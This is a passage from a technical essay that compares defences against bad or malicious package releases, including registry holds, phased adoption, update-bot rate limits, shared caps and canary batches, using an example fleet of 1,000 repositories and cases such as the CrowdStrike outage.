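The account hold applies to a maintainer's account rather than to each release, so almost all releases go out as fast as before. It doesn't protect against a stolen token, a corrupted build or a thief who signs in with the ordinary second factor. An attacker can also wait out the three-day hold if the owner misses the alert. The main drawback is that the hold can block a maintainer who loses his phone, signs in with a recovery code and then needs to publish an urgent fix. If no colleague can publish it for him, the example fleet gets the fix 72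 to 96 hours after it was ready. InfoQ (2026) observed that many of GitHub's security changes this year altered defaults instead of adding options. The account hold is likewise on by default, while most projects still have to opt in to staging.

### A different date for each project

In a May 2026 blog post, Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad proposed a different way to decide who installs new releases first. The post starts with the axios attack, which began shortly after midnight UTC. It was morning in China, Japan and Australia, so developers there were more likely to install the malware than developers asleep in Europe. The post argues that cooldowns in practice leave the early testing to people in the Asia-Pacific region.

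Readers on Lobsters found this puzzling, because attackers and maintainers can publish at any hour. quad replied that many automated jobs run at midnight UTC, but conceded that this was a bold assumption. The assumption doesn't hold for Dependabot, which gives each repository a random time. The proposal doesn't depend on it, though, because spreading adoption out could be useful wherever the first users live.

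The method is phased adoption. The package manager combines an identifier for the project with the package's name, the version number and a digest (a fingerprint of the package file), and computes a hash from them. A hash is a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same inputs. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the hash *h* sets the project's delay:

delay in days = 14 × √*h*.

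Every project can compute its own date without asking the registry, and it gets the same date each time. The dates are unrelated across projects, and across releases within a project.

According to the post, the square root favours early adoption. It does the opposite. If *h* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a project has adopted the release by day *t* when 14 × √*h* is at most *t*, which means that *h* is at most (*t*/14)². The share of projects that have adopted by day *t* is therefore

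(*t*/14)².

By day 7, halfway through the window, only a quarter of projects have the release. The original code, quad's *A spike for phased updates from npm*, uses the same formula and includes a correct comment that about 75% of projects fall past the midpoint. The mistake is in the post's description. The post's worked example is also misleading, because one application installs axios after four hours, and only about one project in 7,000 would get a delay that short. Squaring *h* instead of taking its square root would produce the early adoption that the post describes.

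The slip matters because a late adoption curve gives better protection. In the example fleet, about 5 repositories would have a new release after one day, 46 after three days, and 250 after seven days. If the release misbehaves only under real use, a few projects can discover the problem while most still have the old version. These early adopters resemble the canary batch in a campaign, except that nobody picks them or can stop the rest from updating.

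The published code also differs from the post in a way that affects security. It hashes the time of publication, while the post specifies the digest. An attacker controls the file's contents, so under the post's version he could keep adding meaningless text and recomputing the digest until a chosen target got an early date. Getting a delay under three hours would take around 12,500 attempts on average, which a computer can finish almost instantly. The attacker would need to know the project's identifier, which the code sets to the project's public name by default. A comment in the code recommends replacing it with a secret value, which should prevent the attack.

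Phased adoption handles some ordinary mistakes badly. Suppose a maintainer publishes a faulty release and a repaired one three hours later, but leaves the faulty one on the registry. Because each project gets unrelated adoption dates for the two versions, slightly more than half of the projects reach the date for the faulty version first. In the example fleet, more than 450 repositories would install the faulty version and keep it for about four days on average. Others would avoid it because they would not check for updates until the repaired version was also due. With a uniform cooldown, or none, 125 repositories would install the faulty version. Withdrawing the faulty release would solve this, as would a rule that skips any version with a newer bug fix waiting.

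A participant in the Lobsters discussion expected the scheme to collapse for the same reason Paterson expects cooldowns to. Being late is safer, so organisations would override their dates and move to the last phase. As more of them did so, fewer early users would be left to find problems, and going early would become riskier. The method does not prevent overrides, so its fairness depends on people keeping a default that is against their own interest. Another commenter thought the scheme too complicated for the volunteers who maintain package managers, and preferred a cooldown because its users can choose how much early risk to accept.

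### The example fleet under a hold and under phased adoption

Suppose the registry holds every release for 48 hours, and scanners or maintainers find the bad ones as quickly as before. Release A never becomes installable. Release B becomes installable at hour 48 and is withdrawn at hour 60, so half of the daily checks fall within those 12 hours and 500 repositories adopt it.

These are the same numbers as for a two-day cooldown, but now they cover every way of installing the package. They depend on somebody finding the malware during the hold. If only victims can reveal it, the time to removal is counted from the end of the hold. The hold then only delays the damage, and release A reaches 125 repositories and release B all 1,000.

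The table's figures for phased adoption are calculated as if each repository takes a release the moment its own date arrives. The delay is 14 × *h* days for the even spread and 14 × *h*² days for the early curve.

| Delay | Adopt A (withdrawn after 3 hours) | Adopt B (withdrawn after 60 hours) | Average wait for the urgent fix | Last repository has the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour hold, scanning works | 0 | 500 | 60 hours | 72 hours |
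| 48-hour hold, only victims find malware | 125 | 1,000 | 60 hours | 72 hours |
| Phased, square root | About 0 | 32 | 9.3 days | 14 days |
| Phased, even spread | 9 | 179 | 7 days | 14 days |
| Phased, early curve | 94 | 423 | 4.7 days | 14 days |

The fleet's bot checks only once a day, which adds half a day to the average wait for the fix under phased adoption. Checking daily also lowers the number of repositories that adopt release B to about 21 for the square root and 143 for the even spread.

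A three-day cooldown keeps B out altogether, so phased adoption is slightly worse against an attack of B's length, and it delivers the fix much more slowly. Phased adoption does better against attacks that outlast the cooldown. If a bad release stays online for five days, a three-day cooldown or a 48-hour hold lets it into all 1,000 repositories, while the square-root rule lets it into about 128.

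The fix delays in the table assume no exceptions, and exceptions work differently in the two systems. Under phased adoption, a project's own tool could ignore the date for a security release, and the post acknowledges that such fixes need a different policy. Under a registry hold, the tool can't do this because the release isn't available to download. Dependabot could open its security update only after the registry lifted the hold on the fix. If the registry's staff did that four hours after the upload, the fleet's average wait would fall from 60 hours to 16.

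## Rate limits on pull requests and on publishing

Unlike the delays described so far, a rate limit caps the number of changes, regardless of a release's age. The main update bots already have such limits, mostly to reduce the load on reviewers and build machines. These limits do very little to slow the spread of a bad release across many repositories, because they apply to each repository separately.

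### The limits in Renovate and Dependabot

By default, Renovate opens at most two pull requests an hour in a repository, and none while ten are already open. Renovate's *Configuration Options* explains the hourly limit with the example of a project that has just started using the bot. Renovate may have dozens of updates to propose, and each new pull request starts the project's automated tests. Every merge starts more test runs, because Renovate rebases the remaining branches (rebuilds them on top of the newly merged code). With a limit of one or two an hour, the updates arrive over a day or so and developers can keep up. Mend's *Common practices for Renovate configuration* says the limit of ten is meant to reduce noise.

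The hourly limit resets at the start of each clock hour, so Renovate can open two pull requests at 10:59 and two more at 11:00. It also doesn't count rebases. Projects that need tighter control of their build machines can cap commits per hour, an option that is off by default and covers both new branches and automatic rebases. Renovate's *Default Presets* includes ready-made settings for one, two or four pull requests an hour, and one that removes all of these limits in a single line.

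Dependabot limits only the number of open pull requests. Its options reference gives a default of five for version updates, and a project can set a different limit for each package ecosystem.

| Limit | Default | Counted for | Purpose | Security updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate: new pull requests | 2 an hour | Each repository | Test load, manageable merging | Exempt |
| Renovate: open pull requests | 10 | Each repository | Less noise | Exempt, unless the project sets a separate limit |
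| Renovate: commits | Off | Each repository | Test load | Exempt |
| Dependabot: open pull requests | 5 | Each ecosystem in a repository | Less noise | Separate limit of 10 |

A limit on open pull requests doesn't reduce the number of updates someone has to handle. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* looks at GCToolkit, a Microsoft library for analysing Java programs' memory logs. By July 2026, 92 of its 578 commits were Dependabot updates, 61 of them from the previous twelve months. The project had a limit of ten open pull requests, which GitHub calls a symptom of the problem, not a cure. GCToolkit's developers instead switched from daily to monthly checks and grouped each ecosystem's updates into one pull request.

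Grouping updates saves a lot of work, but it makes a cap on pull requests even less useful against malware. A pull request with ten updates counts as one toward the cap, and if one of the ten is malicious, the reviewer also has to read the nine harmless ones.

### A cap for each repository

Suppose every repository in the example fleet has Renovate's limit of two pull requests an hour, and bad release A comes out at 10:00. In the next hour, the bot checks about 42 repositories and opens one pull request in each, which is half the hourly limit. The same happens in each of the following two hours, so 125 repositories have the release by 13:00, when the registry withdraws it. Bad release B reaches all 1,000 repositories, and the urgent fix takes an average of 12 hours, the same as with no limit.

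A stricter per-repository cap wouldn't help, because even at one pull request a day, every repository could still get the bad release as that day's update. The cap delays an update only when other updates in the same repository are ahead of it.

In practice a bot may work faster than the fleet's bot. Mend, the company behind Renovate, runs a hosted version that checks each active repository roughly every three hours, according to Renovate's *Known limitations*. If those checks were evenly spread, the hosted bot could propose release A to nearly all 1,000 repositories before the release was withdrawn, without opening more than one pull request in any of them. Renovate also automerges at most one branch in each run, or two if the first merge makes it run again. But this limit also applies to each repository separately, so it doesn't prevent a bad release from being merged once in every repository.

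### A cap that the whole fleet shares

A cap slows a single release if all the repositories draw on the same allowance. Let *N* be the number of repositories, *c* the number that may take an update each hour, and *r* the removal time in hours. The number of repositories that adopt a bad release is the smaller of

*N* and *c* × *r*.

With a shared cap of 10 repositories an hour, release A reaches 30 repositories in 3 hours and release B reaches 600 in 60 hours. The urgent fix reaches the average repository after about 50 hours and the last one after 100. The calculation assumes that this release is the only update in the queue, and that the cap is below the 42 repositories an hour that the bot would otherwise update.

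| Cap | Adopt A | Adopt B | Average wait for the fix | Last repository has the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 1,000 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 2 an hour in each repository | 125 | 1,000 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 20 an hour, shared | 60 | 1,000 | 25 hours | 50 hours |
| 10 an hour, shared | 30 | 600 | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 5 an hour, shared | 15 | 300 | 100 hours | 200 hours |

Halving the cap halves the number of repositories that a bad release can reach, but it doubles the wait for the fix. The last repository gets the fix after *N*/*c* hours, so as long as the bad release doesn't reach the whole fleet,

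repositories exposed × hours until the last fix = *N* × *r*.

For release B this is always 60,000. To limit B to 125 repositories, the owners would need a cap of about two an hour across the entire fleet, and the last repository would not get the fix for 20 days.

A three-day cooldown is much more worthwhile against release B. It keeps B out of every repository and delivers the fix to the last one after 96 hours, while a shared cap of 10 an hour takes about as long and lets B into 600. The cap does better when people discover a problem only by using the release. In the earlier case, where the registry withdraws a release three hours after the first installation, a three-day cooldown still lets the release into 125 repositories. The shared cap lets it into 30, and the first of them starts using it immediately, so a fault can appear three days sooner.

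A three-day cooldown followed by a cap of 10 an hour keeps out A and B, and the fault that shows only in use reaches no more than 30 repositories. But a fix without a security bypass would take an average of 122 hours to reach a repository, and 172 hours to reach the last one.

A cap on merges offers less protection than a cap on pull requests. If the bot proposes release A at its usual speed and only merges are limited, 30 repositories merge it but up to 125 run it on their build machines. A cap by itself also never stops a rollout. The bot would keep sending a faulty release to ten repositories an hour until somebody intervened, unlike a batched campaign that halts on a sign of failure.

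### Where a shared cap already exists

Renovate has one setting that may limit commits across repositories. Companies that run the bot on their own servers can limit the number of commits it makes in each run, and one run may cover every repository that the bot's account can access. According to Renovate's *Self-Hosted configuration options*, the limit is meant to reduce test load and is off by default. The document describes a limit for the whole run but doesn't explicitly state that repositories share it, so an administrator should test this before relying on it.

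If they do share it, an hourly run with a limit of ten commits would resemble the fleet's shared cap. The limit would also cover routine updates, so any one release would usually spread more slowly than the table suggests. If each run started from the top of the same list of repositories, the first few would always get new releases early and the last might wait a very long time. The company could therefore put repositories with good tests and few secrets first.

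A slower schedule can have much the same effect without a shared counter. If the fleet's repositories each checked once in 30 days, on evenly spread dates, release A would reach about 4 of them and release B about 83. The dates need to be spread because if all the checks fell on the same day, a bad release that was online that day could reach the whole fleet, although most bad releases would miss it completely. Routine updates would take an average of 15 days either way, which GitHub considers acceptable for a mature library whose dependencies are stable.

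GitHub's limit on its API, which programs use to create pull requests and comments, is also shared across repositories. As of 2025, the general limit was 80 content-creating requests a minute and 500 an hour per account. The limit is meant to keep the service available and prevent spam, so it is far too high to slow a bad change much. If each pull request needs one such request, a single account could open 500 in the first seven minutes and reach all 1,000 repositories in just over an hour. The bot in the example fleet, at 42 an hour, would stay far below the limit.

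### The order of the queue

When a cap makes updates wait, their order determines how long an urgent one takes. By default, Renovate starts with the smallest changes. It first adds fixed versions and commit hashes to dependencies that lack them, then updates existing hashes, and then proposes patch, minor and major version updates, in that order.

Suppose a repository has 24 small bug-fix updates waiting when an urgent fix arrives in a larger release, one that changes the middle version number. Renovate opens the 24 smaller updates first, which takes 12 hours at two pull requests an hour. If ten pull requests are already open and nobody merges or closes any, Renovate doesn't open the urgent one. A developer can give a package a higher priority so that its updates go first, but somebody has to know that the package is urgent, and the limit of ten still applies.

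This order also happens to favour some attacks. The malicious axios release was numbered as a small bug fix, so Renovate would have proposed it before most legitimate feature releases. Updates that change a commit hash but not the version, like those in the trivy-action attack, come even earlier.

When GitHub has issued a vulnerability alert about the version that a repository uses, Renovate opens a pull request for the fix regardless of its hourly limits, its limit on open pull requests and its schedule. A project that receives many alerts at once can set a separate limit on open security pull requests, such as five in addition to five routine ones, but it cannot apply the hourly limits to them.

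Dependabot's security updates don't wait for the version-update schedule or count toward the limit on version updates. They have a separate, fixed limit of ten open pull requests per repository. While ten are open, an eleventh fix has to wait, even if it is the most serious.

Both arrangements depend on settings that may not be turned on in a repository. Renovate needs the dependency graph (GitHub's list of what the repository uses) and Dependabot alerts. Dependabot needs both of those and its security updates. Without these settings, the bot treats a security fix as a routine release. It also treats a fix as routine if the earlier release crashes but has no security flaw.

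With a shared cap, the queue can be much longer. Suppose the cap is 10 pull requests an hour and the fleet's bot has 500 routine ones waiting when the urgent fix comes out.

| How the bot treats the fix | Average wait | Last repository has the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the end of the queue | 100 hours | 150 hours |
| Goes to the front, but the cap still applies | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| Is exempt from the cap | 12 hours | 24 hours |

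Giving the fix priority saves 50 hours, but the fix still takes more than four days to reach everyone. Exempting it from the cap restores the original speed, so a bot with a shared cap should exempt fixes for severe vulnerabilities.

The backlog would delay a bad release too. Release B would spend 50 of its 60 hours waiting behind the routine updates and reach only 100 repositories. This is unreliable protection, because the delay would disappear as soon as developers cleared the queue.

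### Caps on publishing

Registries could also limit how many releases an account may publish. This could help against worms and against attackers who take over an account with rights to many packages. It would not prevent a single bad release of a popular package, because the attacker needs only one upload.

In the AntV attack of May 2026, one npm account published 639 malicious versions in 22 minutes, so any limit npm had was too high to prevent the attack. crates.io, the public registry for Rust, has used a much lower limit. As of 2025, an account could publish 30 new versions of existing packages at once and then one more each minute. For new packages, the limit was five at once and then one more every ten minutes. This stricter limit mainly hinders people who upload spam or claim names in bulk.

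The crates.io rule would have held the AntV attacker to about 52 versions in those 22 minutes. It would delay honest publishers only slightly. A project that releases 42 packages together, as TanStack might, would need 12 extra minutes.

But a cap for each account has the same weakness as a cap for each repository. ChainDrop published 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours and affected at least 14 organisations. If the worm had spread those versions evenly across 14 accounts, the crates.io rule would have allowed about 270 per account in four hours, or 3,780 in total, so the cap wouldn't have slowed it. A registry-wide cap would have, but it would also have delayed every maintainer who had nothing to do with the attack. A registry would probably do better to hold an account's releases and contact its owner when the account suddenly publishes many versions.

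### When reviewers are the limit

If a person has to approve each pull request, the number that people can read in an hour acts as a rate limit, even if nobody has set one. AI coding tools have made it easier to submit more pull requests than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

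By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI tools wrote about 90% of them. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

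If 39% of the earlier pull requests received a written comment, and 21% of 3.1 times as many did later, the number of commented pull requests grew by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Over the same period, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the additional pull requests did not receive it.

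The figures exclude pull requests from bots, so any that Dependabot or Renovate opened would have added to the load. The bots' limits don't help much, since each bot counts only its own pull requests. A repository could stay within Renovate's limit of two an hour even if coding agents opened twenty in the same hour.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss many defects, as well as malicious code that nobody had noticed. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see a smaller surge.

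AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Harder tasks could partly explain the difference. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically, which probably reduced the measured delay. It had dealt with its shortage of reviewers mostly by requiring human review less often. The researchers recommend that companies set targets for how much code humans review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

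Reviewers can slow a bad release across a fleet if they share many repositories. If one team of ten people reviews every update in the example fleet, and each person can properly check one an hour, the team can approve at most 10 updates per working hour. Release B's 60 hours might include 20 working hours, enough for the team to approve it for 200 repositories if nobody recognised the malware. The team would need 100 working hours, or two and a half weeks of eight-hour days, to approve the urgent fix for all 1,000 repositories. If each repository has its own reviewer instead, all 1,000 can approve the same bad release within an hour of seeing it.

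## Canary batches for a change sent to many repositories

The sender of a campaign chooses the order of the recipients, and so can change ten repositories today and the rest next week. If those ten are a canary batch, the sender watches what happens to them before deciding whether to continue. A staged campaign therefore differs from phased adoption, which fixes each project's date in advance, and from an hourly cap, which lets the next repositories through regardless of what happened to the earlier ones.

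### From the list of repositories to the last batch

Suppose a company wants to replace an outdated function in all its repositories. A staged campaign could go like this.

1. The sender searches the company's code for every repository that uses the function and sorts the results into batches.
2. A script or an AI agent edits a copy of each repository, and the sender reads a sample of the edits.
3. The sender opens pull requests in the canary batch, perhaps ten repositories.
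4. Each repository's tests run on its pull request.
5. The owners, or an automerge rule, merge the pull requests that pass.
6. The sender waits out the soak time while the changed programs go into ordinary use.
7. The sender checks stop conditions written down beforehand, such as "more than 10% of deployments failed" or "anyone reported damaged data".
8. If none applies, the sender moves on to a larger batch and repeats steps 3 to 7. Otherwise the sender stops and reverses the edit in the repositories that have it.

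Spotify has described a system that covers all of these steps except automatically reversing a bad edit. The company keeps its software in thousands of repositories and changes them with a tool called Fleetshift. An engineer supplies a small program that makes the edit, and Fleetshift runs it on a copy of each repository and opens a pull request with the result. The engineer can use a preview mode to read every edit before anyone else receives one. A companion tool, Fleetsweep, puts the edit on a temporary branch in each repository, runs the tests and reports failures to the engineer.

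Another service merges the pull requests that pass their checks. The engineer who sends the change decides whether it should merge automatically, and a team that objects has to opt out and give a reason. Only about 50 of the thousands of repositories had opted out. To reduce surprises, the service merges only during the owning team's working hours, and never at weekends or on holidays.

After a merge, a monitoring service called Firewatch looks for failed deployments and matches them with recent automatic changes. The engineer can divide the repositories into cohorts and set a threshold for how many in the earlier cohorts must deploy a new version successfully before Fleetshift sends it to the next one. Spotify added this option because it couldn't trust pre-merge tests for every kind of program.

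In 2022 Fleetshift opened more than 270,000 pull requests. It merged 77% of them automatically, and people merged another 11%. These rates measure how many changes passed their checks, so they don't measure how many caused trouble afterwards. Over a year, the median campaign targeted 46 repositories, and 22 campaigns changed a thousand or more. A canary batch of ten is more than a fifth of a 46-repository campaign, so staging protects much less there than in a campaign of a thousand.

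### Splitting a change for review

Many large campaigns are split into pieces but not staged. Google's are the best-known example, and Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how the company makes them across its single repository. The author of a change first describes it to a committee of about a dozen people. After they approve it, a tool called Rosie splits the edit into shards along project and ownership boundaries. Rosie tests each shard, sends it to a reviewer and submits it separately. Google can submit thousands of these changes a day.

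Splitting a change makes each edit less likely to conflict with somebody else's work. It also helps with test failures, which are easy to trace in a change of 25 files and very hard to trace in one of 10,000. Rosie also caps the number of unfinished shards in each campaign to limit the load on the shared test machines. But none of this involves waiting to see how the first shard performs in use. Each shard has to be safe to submit by itself, so hundreds can go in on the same day. If the edit contains a fault that the tests miss, splitting it won't keep the fault out of any project.

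Human review may not stop a faulty change either. Wright reports that local owners often give these changes only a cursory look because they trust the people who send them. Google therefore assigns most shards to a "global approver", an expert who approves the routine ones with pattern-matching tools and reads only the unusual ones. Google also ignores tests that have recently been flaky, which sometimes fail for no good reason. Wright accepts that such a test could be the only one to reveal a real fault, but says this is rare. Ignoring these tests is reasonable at Google, where most of these campaigns barely affect how programs behave, but it would be riskier for a campaign that installs a new version of a library.

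Sourcegraph's Batch Changes tool opens pull requests in many repositories, by default as fast as the hosting site's limits allow. The *Batch Changes site admin configuration reference* warns that hundreds or thousands of pull requests can overwhelm the machines that run tests, and offers rollout windows as the remedy. These set a rate for certain hours and days. One example allows ten pull requests an hour from 06:00 to 20:00 UTC on Saturdays and Sundays, or 280 a weekend, so a change to 1,000 repositories would finish on the fourth weekend.

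The window opens the second ten pull requests whether or not the first ten broke anything, so a month-long rollout may be less cautious than it looks. It also opens them at weekends, when the test machines are idle, whereas Spotify avoids merging at weekends. To stage a campaign in Batch Changes, the sender would have to run it on a short list of repositories first and extend the list later.

Uber stages its changes at deployment. It keeps its code in a few large repositories, each used to build hundreds or thousands of services (separately running programs that communicate with each other). *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* examined 500,000 commits to one of these repositories. About 1.4% of the commits affected more than 100 services, and 0.3% (roughly 1,500) affected more than 1,000 services.

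Uber ranks its services from tier 5, the least critical, to tier 0, the most critical. When a commit affects a large number of services, Uber's deployment system deploys it to tier 5 first. A set share of those services must deploy it successfully before tier 4 can follow, and so on up to tier 0. If too many deployments fail, the system alerts the author and won't deploy the commit again without a fix. Services that have a problem return to their previous version automatically.

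| System | What goes out at one time | What has to happen before more goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Rosie | Shards, up to a cap | Earlier shards finish testing and review |
| Sourcegraph's rollout windows | A set number of pull requests an hour | Time passes |
| Spotify's gradual rollout | A cohort of repositories | Enough of the earlier cohorts deploy successfully |
| Uber's tiers | Services of one level of importance | Enough of the less critical tiers deploy successfully |

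### The chance that a batch catches a fault

How large a canary batch should be depends on how common the fault is. Suppose the fault shows in a share *p* of all repositories and the sender picks *n* of them at random. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of showing nothing. All *n* show nothing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the batch catches the fault with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault shows up in 5% of repositories, a batch of 10 has only a 40% chance of catching it. A batch of 50 has a 92% chance, and reaching 95% takes a batch of 59.

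| Share of repositories in which the fault shows | Chance that 10 catch it | Chance that 50 catch it | Chance that 100 catch it | Batch needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | 59 |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 14 |
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 5 |

For a 95% chance of catching a fault that breaks a fraction *p* of repositories, a canary batch needs about 3/*p* repositories. Canary batches are therefore good at finding faults that break a large part of the fleet, but they often miss rare ones. Missing a rare fault matters less because it does less damage if it gets through.

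A second batch can catch many of the faults that a small first batch misses. Suppose the example fleet's owners send a change to 10 repositories, then 90, then 900, and the change has a fault that shows in 5% of them. The first batch has a 40% chance of catching the fault, and the first two together have a 99.4% chance. If the owners stop after the first batch with a failure, the change breaks between three and four repositories on average, compared with 50 if they sent it to all 1,000 at once.

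### Why the real chance is lower

The formula assumes that the sender picks repositories at random, that every affected one gives a visible sign, and that the sign appears before the soak time ends. Real campaigns often violate all three assumptions.

Companies tend to choose canaries that resemble one another, such as the sender's own projects. Suppose a batch of 50 consists of ten sets of five near-identical repositories. If one repository in a set works, so do the other four, so the batch is equivalent to only ten independent trials. Its chance of catching the 5% fault falls from 92% to 40%. A uniform batch causes this trouble when the fleet is mixed. If the whole fleet is similar, a few canaries represent the rest well.

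Weak tests and monitoring can let faults in the batch go unnoticed. If a fault appears in 5% of repositories but people or programs notice it in only 40% of those, they notice it in 2% of all repositories. A batch of 50 then has a 64% chance of revealing the fault.

Faults that appear late have the same effect. Spotify's data pipelines, which are programs that process large sets of data, typically run once an hour or once a day, so a merged change has no immediate effect. Suppose every pipeline in a batch of 50 runs once a day at a random hour and the soak time is six hours. Only a quarter will have run by then, and the chance of catching the 5% fault is 47%. A pipeline may also run without an error but corrupt its data, and the deployment figures would still look normal.

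A sender can improve the chance of catching a fault by deliberately choosing a varied batch. The sender should first list the differences between repositories that could matter for this change, such as language version, build tool, operating system and how often the program runs. The batch should then include at least one repository of each kind, even the rare kinds. If a fault affects only the 50 repositories in the example fleet that still use an old version of Java, ten random canaries will miss it 60% of the time, but a batch that includes one of the 50 will catch it if the fault shows in all of them. Within each kind, the best canary has thorough tests, good monitoring and an owner who is at work that day.

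This conflicts with keeping important systems out of the first batch. Breaking the least critical services does little harm, but they may have little traffic and few tests. Spotify sorts its pipelines into cohorts by both the importance of their data and the quality of their tests and monitoring. Uber has considered giving more weight to results from services with a good record of detecting problems. A reasonable compromise is to start with unimportant services, then include some that closely resemble the critical ones in the second batch.

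### Stop conditions and soak time

Stopping a campaign at the first failure can cause frequent false alarms, because deployments also fail for reasons unrelated to the change. If 2% of deployments fail on an ordinary day, a batch of 90 has an 84% chance of at least one failure even when the change is harmless. Engineers who get false alarms that often will learn to ignore them.

Requiring more failures before stopping makes a fault easier to miss. In a batch of 50, stopping after two failures instead of one lowers the chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of repositories from 92% to 72%. It makes sense to compare the failure rate with the normal rate for those repositories, and to stop sooner when the failures are more serious. The sender can wait for an explanation of one failed deployment, but should stop the campaign after a single report of corrupted data.

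The soak time should be long enough for every program in the batch to do its normal work at least once. That means a full day for a daily pipeline and a month for a monthly billing program. Hardly any sender would wait a month, so a program like that needs a special test run instead.

The waits can easily add up. Uber estimated that, with its first settings, a commit took at least 40 hours to reach tier 1. The rollout finished within the week only if it started before 22:00 UTC on Monday. Much of the delay arose because many teams allow automatic deployment only during business hours. Important services and their new features fell behind because a service waiting for one commit can't automatically deploy later ones either.

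Uber then built a simulator from its deployment records to test other thresholds and larger groups. It found settings that would let every tier proceed within 24 hours for changes that started between Monday and Wednesday, and the first few real changes matched the predictions. One advantage of a campaign across separate repositories is that other work can continue in those that haven't yet received the change.

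### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike gave a costly example of sending a change to everyone at once. Like someone sending a change to many repositories, it could have chosen who received the update first. The update was for the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on each customer's machine, and it made Windows machines crash. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices in that time. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

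CrowdStrike already staged new versions of its sensor, releasing them to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everybody else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update, however, was Rapid Response Content, which defines the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike sent this content out quickly to respond to new attacks, whichever sensor version a customer had chosen, so an organisation that delayed every sensor release could still have received the faulty content within the hour.

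CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template for detection rules that the company introduced in February. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to read the missing value. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field, so the sensor tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the rule because the program also expected 21 inputs.

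CrowdStrike had relied partly on the success of four earlier rules based on the same template, which it released in March and April. But those rules also had a wildcard in the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a rule without one would work. A sender who skips a canary batch because similar changes went well is making the same mistake, since a canary batch tests only the change it receives.

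Ten machines with a recent enough version of the sensor would almost certainly have revealed this fault before millions of others received the update. The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs, and it could affect any machine with such a version, so the share *p* was probably close to 100% among those machines. Withdrawing the update protected only the machines that hadn't yet downloaded it. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

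By August 2024 the company had added stages to its system for releasing this content. A new rule goes to a canary group and then to successively wider rings of machines. After each step, CrowdStrike collects data during a soak time, which it calls bake-in time, and rolls the rule back if problems appear. Customers can also decide when and where to accept the content. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that they can set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or stay on a particular version of the content. The sensor can now also detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to a safe mode.

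Microsoft has since required security companies in its partnership programme to update Windows machines gradually, in rings, and to monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

### Malicious changes

Canaries are much better at catching faults than malicious code. A fault usually harms the canary in a way the owner can see and repair, but malware may do its harm in the first few seconds and leave the program working normally. The axios malware contacted its server within two seconds of installation, so ten canaries with stored passwords could have had them all stolen at the very start of the soak time. If one of the ten belonged to a package maintainer, a worm could have used it to spread outside the campaign.

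The detection formula also fails when harmful behaviour is hidden. If password theft doesn't show up in the tests or deployment figures, *p* is zero in the formula, and a batch of 500 is no more likely to reveal the theft than a batch of ten. The LiteLLM malware might have been just as hard to notice without the bug that froze its victims' computers.

Testing the whole fleet in advance can make things worse if the campaign installs a malicious release, because the tests run that release in every repository before the canary batch starts. A tool like Fleetsweep is still helpful for ordinary faults, since a failed test on a temporary branch harms nobody. To guard against malicious releases, the sender should run the tests on machines that hold no passwords and cannot contact outside servers, or test only the canary repositories at first.

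Even if the canaries show no sign of malware, the soak time still offers some protection because it acts as a cooldown for the repositories outside the canary batch. It doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the campaign tool, who could then put all 1,000 repositories in the first batch. A company can make that harder by having the tool enforce the stages and requiring a second person to approve each larger batch.

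### The example fleet in batches of 10, 90 and 900

Suppose the fleet's owners turn off the update bot for the package and send each release as a campaign instead. They change 10 repositories as soon as the release comes out, 90 more a day later and the last 900 a day after that. Every repository in a batch merges the change immediately.

Bad release A reaches only the first 10 repositories, because the registry withdraws it 21 hours before the second batch. Bad release B stays online for 60 hours. If the canaries reveal the problem within a day, B also stops at 10 repositories. If neither the canaries nor the second batch shows a problem, the last 900 repositories take B at hour 48, so all 1,000 have it before the registry withdraws it. The urgent fix also takes 48 hours to reach the last 900, and the average wait across all 1,000 is about 45 hours.

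| Plan | Adopt A | Adopt B | Average wait for the fix | Last repository has the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | None | Immediately |
| 10, 90 and 900, a day apart; canaries reveal B | 10 | 10 | 45 hours | 48 hours |
| 10, 90 and 900, a day apart; nobody notices B | 10 | 1,000 | 45 hours | 48 hours |
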